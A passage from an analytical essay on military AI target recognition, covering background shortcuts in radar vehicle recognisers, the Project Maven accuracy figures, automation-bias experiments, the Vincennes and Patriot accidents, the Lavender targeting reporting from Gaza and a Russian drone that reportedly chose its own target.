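Researchers have suspected for two decades that recognisers pass the MSTAR test partly by using the grass in the pictures. If one type of tank stood on longer or wetter grass than another in both the training and test pictures, a network could tell the two apart by the ground. Nobody outside the project can check whether this happened, because the details of how the pictures were collected are not public.

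Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, tried to measure how much the ground contributed. They divided each picture into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, replaced these parts with noise in every combination, and recorded how the network's score for the right answer changed. They then used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, to divide the credit among the parts. Across eight networks, the ground's share was between 27 and 50 per cent. It was largest in the network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, where it was almost twice the vehicle's share.

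A simpler test is to remove the vehicle from the picture. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on MSTAR pictures with a large square blanked out in the middle, leaving only a thin frame of grass. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 99.1 per cent with whole pictures.

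Shaya repeated the test on the newer Chinese set, which Liu and his colleagues had designed partly to avoid this problem. The network scored 90.8 per cent on whole pictures and 63.3 per cent with the vehicles removed, while guessing would score 2.5 per cent. It could have been using the position of the blank square to identify the vehicle, so Shaya also tested it on the outline of the square alone, and it scored 5.2 per cent.

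The networks can also recognise vehicles without the background. When Shaya blanked it out instead, they scored 98.5 and 87.3 per cent. Since either part of the picture is enough for a high score, the usual test can't show which part a recogniser is using. The difference could be fatal in an attack, because a recogniser that had learned to associate tanks with a kind of ground might report a tractor parked there as a tank.

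Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its evidence comes from one type of network. The MSTAR result is the best supported, since it agrees with earlier studies going back to 2004.

### New places and new angles

A recogniser that relies on the background should do badly in a new setting. Liu and colleagues tested this by training ten recognisers on pictures from sandy and bare ground and testing them in a city, a factory site and woodland. The best scored 33.6 per cent. In their ordinary test, which uses the same kinds of place for training and testing, the best score was 96.4 per cent, but the recogniser that achieved it scored 19.5 per cent across the new places and 2.7 per cent in the woodland.

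The comparison is slightly unfair, because the recognisers had fewer than a third as many training pictures in the harder test. Shaya's version avoids this problem. His network, trained only on the sandy and bare ground, scored 96.8 per cent on fresh pictures from those places and 22.8 per cent in the new ones. Removing the background raised the score in the new places to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors, but the network still did poorly with the vehicle alone.

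Even the scores in familiar places may be too high. Shaya warns against randomly dividing pictures between training and testing, because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. The official split behind the 96.4 per cent is random, so some test pictures are probably close copies of training pictures.

Newer models have not yet solved the problem. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Its developers trained it on about 180,000 radar images, which might have taught it to attend to vehicles. In Shaya's tests it matched the older type of network on whole images. With the vehicle removed, it scored four to six percentage points higher than the older network, so it had learned more from the background. In new places it scored 16.8 per cent, below the older network, although Liu and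 colleagues found the opposite order. Shaya also tested two models that link images with language, one of them built for radar. He used them without further training and reports only that they did much worse on MSTAR than networks adapted to the task. This is very little evidence, and none of these radar tests shows how well a 2026 model would perform on ordinary drone video.

The angle matters about as much as the place. Shaya trained networks on pictures from one or more angles of depression and tested them at others, always with the same number of training pictures:

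| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 57% |
| 30 degrees | 39% |
| 45 degrees | 26% |

Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on new pictures from that angle. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles didn't help, though a larger collection might. Changing the radar's frequency band did much less harm, and the best recogniser in the tests by Liu and colleagues still scored 89.2 per cent.

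A real army would have pictures of most vehicles from most angles, with some gaps. To imitate this, Shaya left 10 of the 40 types out of the training pictures at one angle but included them at another, 45 degrees away. At the angle with the gap, the network recognised the missing types only 9 per cent of the time. It did better, at 22.4 per cent, when it had no pictures of any vehicle from that angle. With the partial collection, it labelled 89.5 per cent of the pictures of missing types as one of the 30 types it knew from that angle, apparently because it had learned that anything seen from there must be one of them. It scored 68.6 per cent on those 30 types, so someone who tested it only on them would have thought it fairly competent.

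Shaya calls these answers confident misidentifications. He recorded which type the network chose but reports no confidence scores, and the network had no way to answer "unknown", so "confident" is a guess. His proposed remedy doesn't depend on that guess. Operators normally know the radar's viewing angle, so the system can compare it with the angles in its training pictures of each vehicle type and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. People would fix this rule in advance, but it would catch some errors that a confidence threshold would miss.

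Actual operations could be harder than any of these tests. Liu and colleagues parked their vehicles well apart, left out crowded car parks, and took most of their pictures on dry nights with little wind. They also had to omit some vehicles that were too hidden by other objects to label. Dudgeon adds that military vehicles change shape as crews open hatches, turn turrets or cover a load with canvas. But a fielded system may have several views of the same vehicle, other sensors, or training pictures from the district it is searching. Any of these could make it perform much better than a test on single pictures suggests.

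*From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College's press, says it is reasonable to trust a model that identifies enemy vehicles if it has given accurate and repeatable results under its expected conditions of use. Operators can in principle check its answers and have it retrained if it proves faulty. This is sensible for a recogniser that advises an analyst who has time to look, but in an autonomous weapon the check would come after the attack. The requirement about expected conditions is also hard to meet, because a recogniser can lose three-quarters of its accuracy when it moves from sandy ground to a town.

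### Project Maven and human analysts

Military Times reports that Project Maven, a system in actual use, correctly identifies objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate falls below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times attributes these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

These figures are hard to interpret. Other second-hand accounts apply them to tanks in particular, and the lowest one to snow. None of the accounts explains whether the analysts and the software worked on the same pictures, or whether the analysts' own rate also fell in bad weather, as one would expect. "Correctly identifies" might mean that Maven missed the other 40 per cent of objects or that it misidentified them. Only misidentification would put a civilian vehicle on a list of targets. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing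 Project Maven* repeated an earlier claim of about 80 per cent accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings one week into the first combat trials. The two figures may measure quite different things, so they don't show that Maven got worse.

The Maven data also date from 2024 at the latest. Vision models have improved a great deal since then, so the data are best read as a record of past performance. By the Pentagon's own account, the software working alone was then well behind the people it was supposed to help.

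According to the National Academies study, users are expected to judge an AI system against how well the work went before they had it. For Maven this would mean comparing analysts who use it with analysts who don't. The published percentages don't show whether Maven improves analysts' work, because software that is right 60 per cent of the time could still help if it finds things they overlook, or make their work worse if they accept its mistakes.

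### What the answer key leaves out

None of these tests directly measures the ability to tell military objects from civilian ones, which the rule of distinction requires. The vehicles in MSTAR are all military, and those in the Chinese set are all civilian. Liu and colleagues mixed the two sets in one test with 50 types, and their best recogniser scored 85.2 per cent. But that score counts mistaking a bus for a van the same as mistaking it for a tank. The two sets also came from different radars, in different countries, about thirty years apart, so a network could probably separate most of the military vehicles from the civilian ones by the style of the picture.

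Better tests could fix that, but not the deeper problem that testers can only score a recogniser against what they know, which is usually the type of vehicle. Liu and colleagues took their labels from ordinary photographs and from records of which vehicle they had parked where. They labelled pickups as trucks, noting that a pickup can carry either people or goods. A pickup can also carry fighters, and such records would not show this.

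If a valley contains 100 pickups of the same model, five of which belong to a militia, a perfect recogniser set to find that model will report all 100 and nothing else. Its detection rate will be 100 per cent and its false alarm rate zero, but 95 of the vehicles it reports will be civilian. A good test result is a much better guide to whether a target is lawful when the target is an enemy submarine or air-defence radar, because its type almost determines its legal status.

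Recognition systems are even further from being able to identify hostile intent. A picture can show a lorry driving fast towards a checkpoint, but not whether the driver is attacking it, rushing a sick child to hospital, or unaware of the soldiers. Developers could train a network on pictures that people had labelled "hostile" and "not hostile", and could report its accuracy. But unless someone had found out what each driver meant to do, the score would only measure how often the network agreed with the labellers, who had also seen only the picture.

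## What experiments on people using recognition aids show

An army that distrusts its recognition software can have a person approve each target before anyone fires. It relies on that person to add what the software lacks, such as knowing that farmers drive a particular road on market day, or noticing that two men on a hilltop are doing push-ups. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people who check machines add much, first with cockpit gauges and later with simulated rifles and drones.

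People who check a machine's output can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to follow the machine even when other information contradicts it, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can erode a user's ability to control the system. Psychologists call it an error of commission when an analyst approves a strike on a farmer's pickup because the software drew a box round it, and an error of omission when she overlooks an ambulance because the software drew no box round it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

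*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Mary Cummings, 2006) describes an early experiment by Skitka and colleagues that shows how strong automation bias can be. People watched simple gauges while doing a second task, and an automated aid told them what to do. They could have checked the gauges to see when the aid was wrong, but 39 out of 40 made errors of commission, meaning they followed its incorrect instructions. A gauge holds people's attention much less than a person with a rifle does, so the result may not carry over to targeting.

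### Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

One device for preventing friendly fire uses a unit on the soldier's gun that sends a laser signal and a transponder on a comrade's helmet that answers it. An answer means the person is a friend, but if there is no answer, the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a comrade whose transponder is broken.

How a soldier should treat someone who sends no reply depends on how often friends' transponders fail. Suppose he meets 50 friends and 50 enemies. If 80 per cent of the friends' transponders answer, 60 people send no reply, and 50 of them, or 83 per cent, are enemies. If only half the transponders answer, 75 people send no reply, and 67 per cent are enemies. He should be slower to shoot in the second case, but only if he knows the failure rate.

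Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps people to know how reliable a recognition aid is. In a simulator, 24 participants decided whether to shoot at figures, with and without the aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. Bryant (2009) describes how they measured reliance on the aid in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian defence project that included this work. They worked out each participant's general readiness to shoot from the shares of enemies and friends the participant shot, and compared it with the readiness that would have given the best results with that aid. They did not just count how often participants agreed with the aid, because participants could have reached the same answer without relying on it.

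The participants who knew how reliable the aid was came closer to the best level of reliance on it. The others had trouble estimating its reliability. Participants who trusted the aid more also relied on it more, but beliefs about its reliability did not closely match how much participants used it.

This is encouraging, but the researchers could tell participants the aid's true accuracy because they had set it themselves. An army often can't do this, because a recogniser's accuracy can fall sharply in a new place. A soldier who has been told that the aid is 90 per cent accurate may then rely on it most confidently where that figure is wrong.

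An "unknown" reading from a recognition aid may also be more dangerous than the arithmetic suggests. Scott Danielson and colleagues ran five experiments, reported in Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024), in which 2,204 people considered a dilemma about a military pilot and a bystander. Participants tended to assume that an unidentified bystander was an enemy. They had no recognition aid, but someone whose aid reports "unknown" would be in much the same position.

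Jamieson and Hollands later studied aids that recognise targets from pictures. In the set-up they described to Motherboard, a soldier stands in a room surrounded by screens and looks down a modified rifle, and yellow boxes appear in the sight around some of the figures. The researchers tell him beforehand how reliable the system is, usually between 50 and 100 per cent, and whether it finds some kinds of people more readily than others. Hollands said that detection was much better with the aid than without it, whichever way the aid was biased. Jamieson concludes that such an aid doesn't have to be perfect, or even as good as a soldier, if a person pulls the trigger and understands its limits.

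Hollands gave no figures, and detecting more targets is only part of the task. He also said that people who knew the system's bias tended to show the same bias. That may be a sensible use of the information, but it means the soldier's answers partly repeat the machine's.

### Advice about aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants identified aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

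People's reliance on the algorithm depended partly on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and people's general trust in AI also affected their reliance. The sample is far better than one made up of students, but it provides little direct evidence about soldiers, since hardly any of the participants identify aircraft as part of their job.

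In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, received the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets could have been more prone to bias, because officers under pressure for speed might delegate too much, or less prone, because cadets learn about military technology and expect to depend on it in combat. They were less prone to bias than the public, and their trust better matched the quality of the advice.

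Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps but say they can't prove it. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public also answered at least two years earlier, before many people had much experience with chatbots giving fluent but wrong answers. Only 45 per cent of the invited cadets completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. Any of these factors could explain part of the result.

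### Advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 135 people in the laboratory and 423 online. Each participant played a drone operator and saw a rapid series of aerial pictures, each marked with a symbol for an enemy or for civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so that its advice would be worthless.

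When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on their first answers to about 50 per cent on their final ones. The researchers had tried to make participants take the task seriously by showing them pictures of children and of the destruction after a drone strike, and had warned them that the robot could be wrong. Making the robot more human-like had at most a modest effect.

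An Australian experiment seems to contradict this. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 81 officer cadets act as gunners at a remote weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting colleagues on foot. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In some, a person emerged and eventually produced a rifle or an odd-looking camera; in others, it was a gun or a phone. The screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or none. Cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

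The labels made no significant difference. The researchers thought the clips might be too clear, so they dimmed and blurred them for a second group. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the cadets were looking at the person they might shoot, whereas the people in Holbrook's experiments had only a fading memory of a picture. An operator with a poor infrared image probably falls somewhere between. The Australian labels were also wrong half the time, which made them easy to distrust. The second group had only 27 cadets, who made 162 decisions for each set of clips, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

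The cadets ignored the labels but still often judged badly. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often cadets decided correctly when the screen showed a wrong label for a person in military clothing. The estimate was about 94 per cent when he held a rifle and 32 per cent when he held the camera, or 20 per cent for the camera if the pictures were blurred. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues read their results as showing some hesitation about pulling the trigger, but by these estimates the cadets mostly shot the man with the camera. The cadets also generally felt sure that they had decided correctly. A recogniser that could identify the camera could have helped them if they had followed its labels.

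The largest military sample comes from Israel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which reports two experiments with 2,015 military personnel. The researchers used a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting to test how its advice affected decisions about strikes. They found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the system's advice reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

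This is evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve anything a computer suggests. However, someone who distrusts software in general will reject good recommendations along with bad ones, and an explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice helps only if the advice is good. People in an experiment also know they are being watched, and they have no commander waiting for the next target.

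### How much of the outcome depends on the person

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) offers a way to calculate how much the attacks depend on the person checking the recogniser, assuming he is careful and uses its advice as well as anyone could. It measures causal responsibility, which is the person's actual contribution to what happens. Moral and legal responsibility are separate matters, though people usually take some causal contribution to be a condition of blame.

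The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone knows it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. An event that happens 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because there is so little left to find out. If each outcome x has probability p(x), the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Let Z be what happens to a vehicle, attack or no attack, and let Y be the recogniser's verdict on it. The person's share is

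Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether the vehicle will be attacked, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the recogniser's verdict is known. The share is 0 if the verdict removes all the uncertainty and 1 if it removes none.

In a hypothetical case, a recogniser examines 1,000 vehicles and reports 200 as targets. An officer, who must authorise each attack, approves 198 of the 200 and orders no attacks on the other 800.

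1. The chance that a given vehicle is attacked is 198 in 1,000, which gives an entropy of about 0.72 bits.
2. For the 800 vehicles that the recogniser dismissed, its verdict leaves no uncertainty.
3. For the 200 that it reported, the officer approves 99 per cent, which leaves 0.08 bits. These are a fifth of all the vehicles, so the average over the whole thousand is about 0.016 bits.
4. The officer's share is 0.016 divided by 0.72, or about 2 per cent.

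If he had approved all 200, his share would be zero, even though no missile could leave without his signature. If he had approved only 100, it would be about 43 per cent.

This officer might be lazy, but a conscientious one can also end up with a small share. Douer and Meyer worked out what an ideally rational person would do with a weapon that reports targets and leaves the final decision to him. They describe both the person and the machine by their sensitivity, meaning how well each can tell targets from things that resemble them. The results, when both give the same weight to each kind of mistake, are roughly these:

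| Machine's sensitivity compared with the person's | Person's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Nearly all |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Under 20% |
| More than triple | Close to zero |

A supervisor who identifies targets much less accurately than the recogniser ought to follow its advice, so the better the recogniser gets, the less difference he makes. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, since it may leave someone to take the blame for attacks he hardly affected. In their model it also makes no difference whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless somebody stops it, but the model leaves out time, which is most of the difference between the two in practice.

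The person's share rises again when he and the designers weigh mistakes differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as he is, his share is below 10 per cent if their thresholds are similar, but 40 to 50 per cent if they differ more than tenfold. An operator who cares much more about civilians than whoever set the threshold will overrule even an excellent recogniser fairly often. This is one of the paper's more useful results because it shows that a person can contribute his values as well as his ability to recognise targets.

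The measure captures an officer's influence but cannot distinguish judgement from whim. An officer who tosses a coin over each of the 200 reports gets the same 43 per cent as one who studies them and rejects the 100 that are wrong. An officer who refused every attack would have decided everything, yet his score would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. The measure also counts the influence of the people who built the recogniser and set its threshold as the machine's. A low score for the operator therefore does not mean that nobody is responsible, since responsibility may lie with someone else.

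The weapon example also assumes that the person and the machine have independent information, perhaps because one sees heat and the other sees shape. An analyst looking at the same infrared picture as the software would probably contribute less than the table suggests. The model also has only two categories, targets and non-targets, and the machine is just better or worse at separating them. A recogniser may have no sensitivity at all to who is driving the pickup, while a person who has watched the village for a week may have a good deal. Douer and Meyer expect future weapons to outperform people at distinguishing combatants from civilians, but they don't derive this from their model.

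### Whether people feel as responsible as they are

Douer and Meyer's follow-up, *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), tested the formula in two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with the help of systems of differing ability. The predicted shares of responsibility correlated strongly with what the participants did and with how responsible they said they felt.

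Participants who were poor at the task were the one consistent exception. They relied too little on a system that was much better than they were, and so took on more responsibility than they should have. In another experiment by the same pair, one person did the task while another watched. Both judged the person's share of responsibility similarly overall, but the person doing the task tended to blame bad outcomes on the system, while the watcher made too little allowance for how capable the system was. If that holds outside the laboratory, an operator and the people investigating him may sincerely disagree about whose fault a strike was. Nobody died in these tasks, though, and guilt over a death may not match anyone's estimate of how much the person and the system each contributed to it.

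### What the screen does to the person

Time is the most obvious factor. The crews of American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, according to Cummings. The Australian cadets had about twenty seconds to watch one person, and some complained that this felt too slow. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspect that the cadets would have relied on the labels more if they had felt hurried.

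How an aid displays its reliability also affects how well people use it. In another Toronto experiment that Bryant summarises, which compared different displays, people told friends from enemies better with a symbol that faded as reliability dropped. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was shown in the identification symbol rather than elsewhere on the screen. A percentage in the corner is easier to ignore than fading in the symbol people are already reading.

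There is less direct evidence on whether it matters if people see the advice before or after forming their own judgment. In the aircraft experiments people judged for themselves first, but on a working screen the box normally appears first. Cummings compares automation bias to the way people best remember the most noticeable thing they saw first. Bryant also describes a study of 28 Canadian reservists who patrolled a simulated village without any recognition aid. When they were warned of a general threat in their instructions, they reported more people as hostile but were no better at finding those who really were, and they made slightly more false identifications. A box on a screen may have the same effect as that warning. Asking the operator to record what she sees before the software shows its classification would at least preserve one independent opinion. She might still change her mind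 afterwards, as some people did in Holbrook's experiments, where they also answered first.

Cummings is more worried about conscience than accuracy. She argues that a weapon's interface can become a "moral buffer", which lets its user feel distant from a killing because the target is far away and appears only as a symbol. The computer also seems to have some authority, so the user feels the decision was partly the computer's. On this account, the level of automation a designer chooses affects how responsible the user feels.

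Her main evidence is Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an authority told people to give a "learner" what they believed were electric shocks. She reports that 35 per cent refused to go on when the learner was in another room and 70 per cent when they could see him. The second figure comes from a version in which the participant had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate. With the learner merely in the same room, 60 per cent refused, so the effect of distance is still large. But Milgram's participants faced a person giving orders. It is also unclear whether a screen always adds distance, since a drone's camera may show its operator a victim more closely than a gunner ever sees one. The Israeli finding that people became warier of the algorithm as collateral damage rose also suggests that the buffer, if it exists, is weaker in some situations.

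Cummings suggests holding people accountable for their decisions. In a flight simulator, participants who knew they would have to justify their performance made fewer errors of both omission and commission. She also recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people tend to make less effort in a group and may come to see the computer as another member. An army that adds two more approvers as a safeguard could therefore end up with three people who each assume someone else has checked.

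### From volunteers to trained crews

Laboratory tasks are good at isolating causes. Holbrook and colleagues made the robot's advice random, so they could be sure that people who followed it were not responding to real information. An army could never run that test on live targets. But laboratory tasks can't show how often people would follow such advice in the field. Volunteers reversed themselves in most disagreements with the robot, but that does not mean a drone crew will.

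Training might raise or lower the rate. The West Point cadets did better than the public, but expertise does not reliably protect people. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Cadets are also not yet crew members, and only 4 of the 81 cadets in Australia had any combat experience, while 68 had played shooting games.

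Working conditions differ even more. A volunteer sees a dozen clips in 20 minutes, many of them wrongly labelled, and soon learns to be suspicious. A crew might see a thousand correct reports before a false one arrives at the end of a night shift. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If so, a crew would be least ready for a rare mistake after months with an excellent recogniser, and a short experiment with a bad recogniser would not reveal this.

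Armies could learn more by testing people at their normal work. Airport security services already insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags to see whether staff notice them. During exercises, an army could label a tractor as a tank once every few hundred pictures in its analysts' queue and count how many of these errors the analysts miss.

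## What accident inquiries and war reporting show

Planting errors in an exercise would show how often crews miss them, but the crews would not be under real threat. Evidence from real attacks comes mostly from accident inquiries, which are thorough but rare, and from journalists, who are quicker but often depend on sources with something to gain. In one American air defence accident, on a warship in 1988, the crew misread a system that had the right information, while in another, in Iraq in 2003, missile crews accepted a system's incorrect output.

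### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar to its weapons, tracked the plane correctly. The recordings show the plane climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but sailors in the control room reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers had just under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The crew radioed warnings, got no answer and launched two missiles. All 290 people on the airliner died.

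The report of an F-14 seems to have begun when a sailor left his transponder reader set to the airport's distance while the airliner flew on. Investigators thought he had probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there.

The supposed descent is harder to explain. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the plane's altitude was changing. The crew had to calculate the change themselves from readings taken at different times, in the middle of a battle. The US Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. They attributed the false reports mainly to stress and to sailors unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected.

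Both explanations are probably right. A sailor who expects an attack and has to work out in his head whether a plane is climbing is likely to get the answer he expects. The word "climbing" on the screen would have been harder to misread, and the military's review of the accident recommended looking into such a display.

The accident is therefore poor evidence for keeping machines out of such decisions. The ship's computer had the correct information, but the person who made the final decision still shot down an airliner. The accident isn't evidence for automatic fire either, because the plane was flying towards a ship in combat and not answering its warnings, so a target profile based on motion might have matched it too.

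### Patriot crews in Iraq

Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew can either approve each launch or use an automatic mode in which the system fires unless somebody stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a battery detected a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would therefore have threatened the battery itself. The Tornado's transponder did not respond, probably because of a fault, and the crew fired in what they took to be self-defence. On 2 April another battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire.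 The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and the missiles hit an American F/A-18.

The British inquiry found that the Tornado was lost only because several faults coincided. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover types from all over the world, although Iraq posed little threat of that kind. The Patriot crew had trained to recognise threats in general but not to spot false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had limited information about other aircraft in the air. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed unreliable transponder identification, poor sharing of information between units, and operating procedures that left too much to the machine. Cummings adds that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that operators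 admitted they lacked training.

More time alone would have done little for the crew that shot down the Tornado, although critics tend to stress that crews had only ten seconds to veto a launch. Nearly everything the crew knew about the object came from the system that had misclassified it. They could have got a reason to veto the launch only from another source, such as a headquarters that knew where the British jets were. Anyone who designs a veto therefore has to give operators a second source of information as well as a way to stop the launch.

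In both accidents, the crews were in a war zone and expecting an attack, and each accepted the answer that meant it was under attack. They did so even though the sailors arguably trusted the machine too little and the Patriot crews trusted it too much. Two accidents can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a frightened crew may follow or ignore a machine depending on whether its output confirms the danger they expect.

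### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Israel acknowledges using software to help choose targets in Gaza, but disputes most of what its own officers have told journalists about it. The two best-known systems are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings to attack, and Lavender, which rates people. Both are decision-support systems rather than recognisers, because they work from intelligence records instead of live sensor images, but they raise the same problems about thresholds and checking.

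The Gospel's speed is fairly well established. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in an interview that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, whose investigation appeared in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man.

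At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man marked because he shared a fighter's name or had been given a fighter's old phone.

The officers also said that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Intelligence staff had reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about nine in ten had links to one of the groups. If that error rate held for all 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, although the army did not attack everyone on the list.

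This figure gives the share of reports that were right, which a false alarm rate does not, but it depends on what the checkers counted as a link to Hamas. A clerk or policeman employed by the Hamas government may be linked to Hamas and still be a civilian. The figure also depends on the threshold the staff were using when they took the sample. One officer told Abraham that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, so the error rate on those days was probably higher.

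People made some of the most lethal choices in Abraham's account, and those choices did not depend on the software's accuracy. Officers said that commanders allowed them to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant. That limit would have been the same even if the list of militants had contained no errors.

The Israeli military denied having a list of people to kill. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to Outlook India's summary of the official position, human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them, and operational commanders decide whether to strike.

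In both accounts, an officer approved each target, so the dispute is over how much thought officers gave each one. An army's description of its procedure shows what officers are supposed to do, while Abraham's sources say what they did. Those sources are anonymous and outsiders can't check their claims, but several officers gave similar accounts, which makes them hard to dismiss. Records of how long officers spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would settle much of the dispute. If they rejected almost none, their share of causal responsibility, as Douer and Meyer measure it, was close to zero.

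*(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest*, from the Polish news site OKO.press, argues that a human operator can protect the military hierarchy, because the operator becomes the person responsible for a wrongful attack. Without an operator, investigators have to look at the commanders and politicians who put the system into use. The law can hold commanders responsible for unlawful orders whoever approves the final step. Still, the argument is plausible as a description of where blame tends to fall in practice, and an officer with only 20 seconds per name would be a convenient person to blame.

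### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14.5 kilometres from the front. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

In August the New York Times reported that the drone had selected its own final target. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* gives the Times's account in Spanish. Operators programmed the drone, a mass-produced fixed-wing model called the Molniya, to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, software trained to recognise certain objects selected one to hit, most probably a propane tank. This account comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team that examined the wreckage of this and other drones.

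Other explanations fit some of the evidence equally well:

| Evidence | Would it also fit a drone that only follows a set route? |
|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator, and no radio signals | Yes |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | Yes, if the drone steers by landmarks |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | Yes, for the same reason |
| Code listing the kinds of target to recognise and attack | No |

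El País concedes that a missing antenna proves little, since a drone can follow a preprogrammed route, but adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. The second claim goes too far, because the drone stayed on course by comparing the stored pictures with its camera images, which would be reason enough to carry a small computer. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* notes that Ukrainian intelligence reported finding the same module in another weapon, a new Russian cruise missile, in August.

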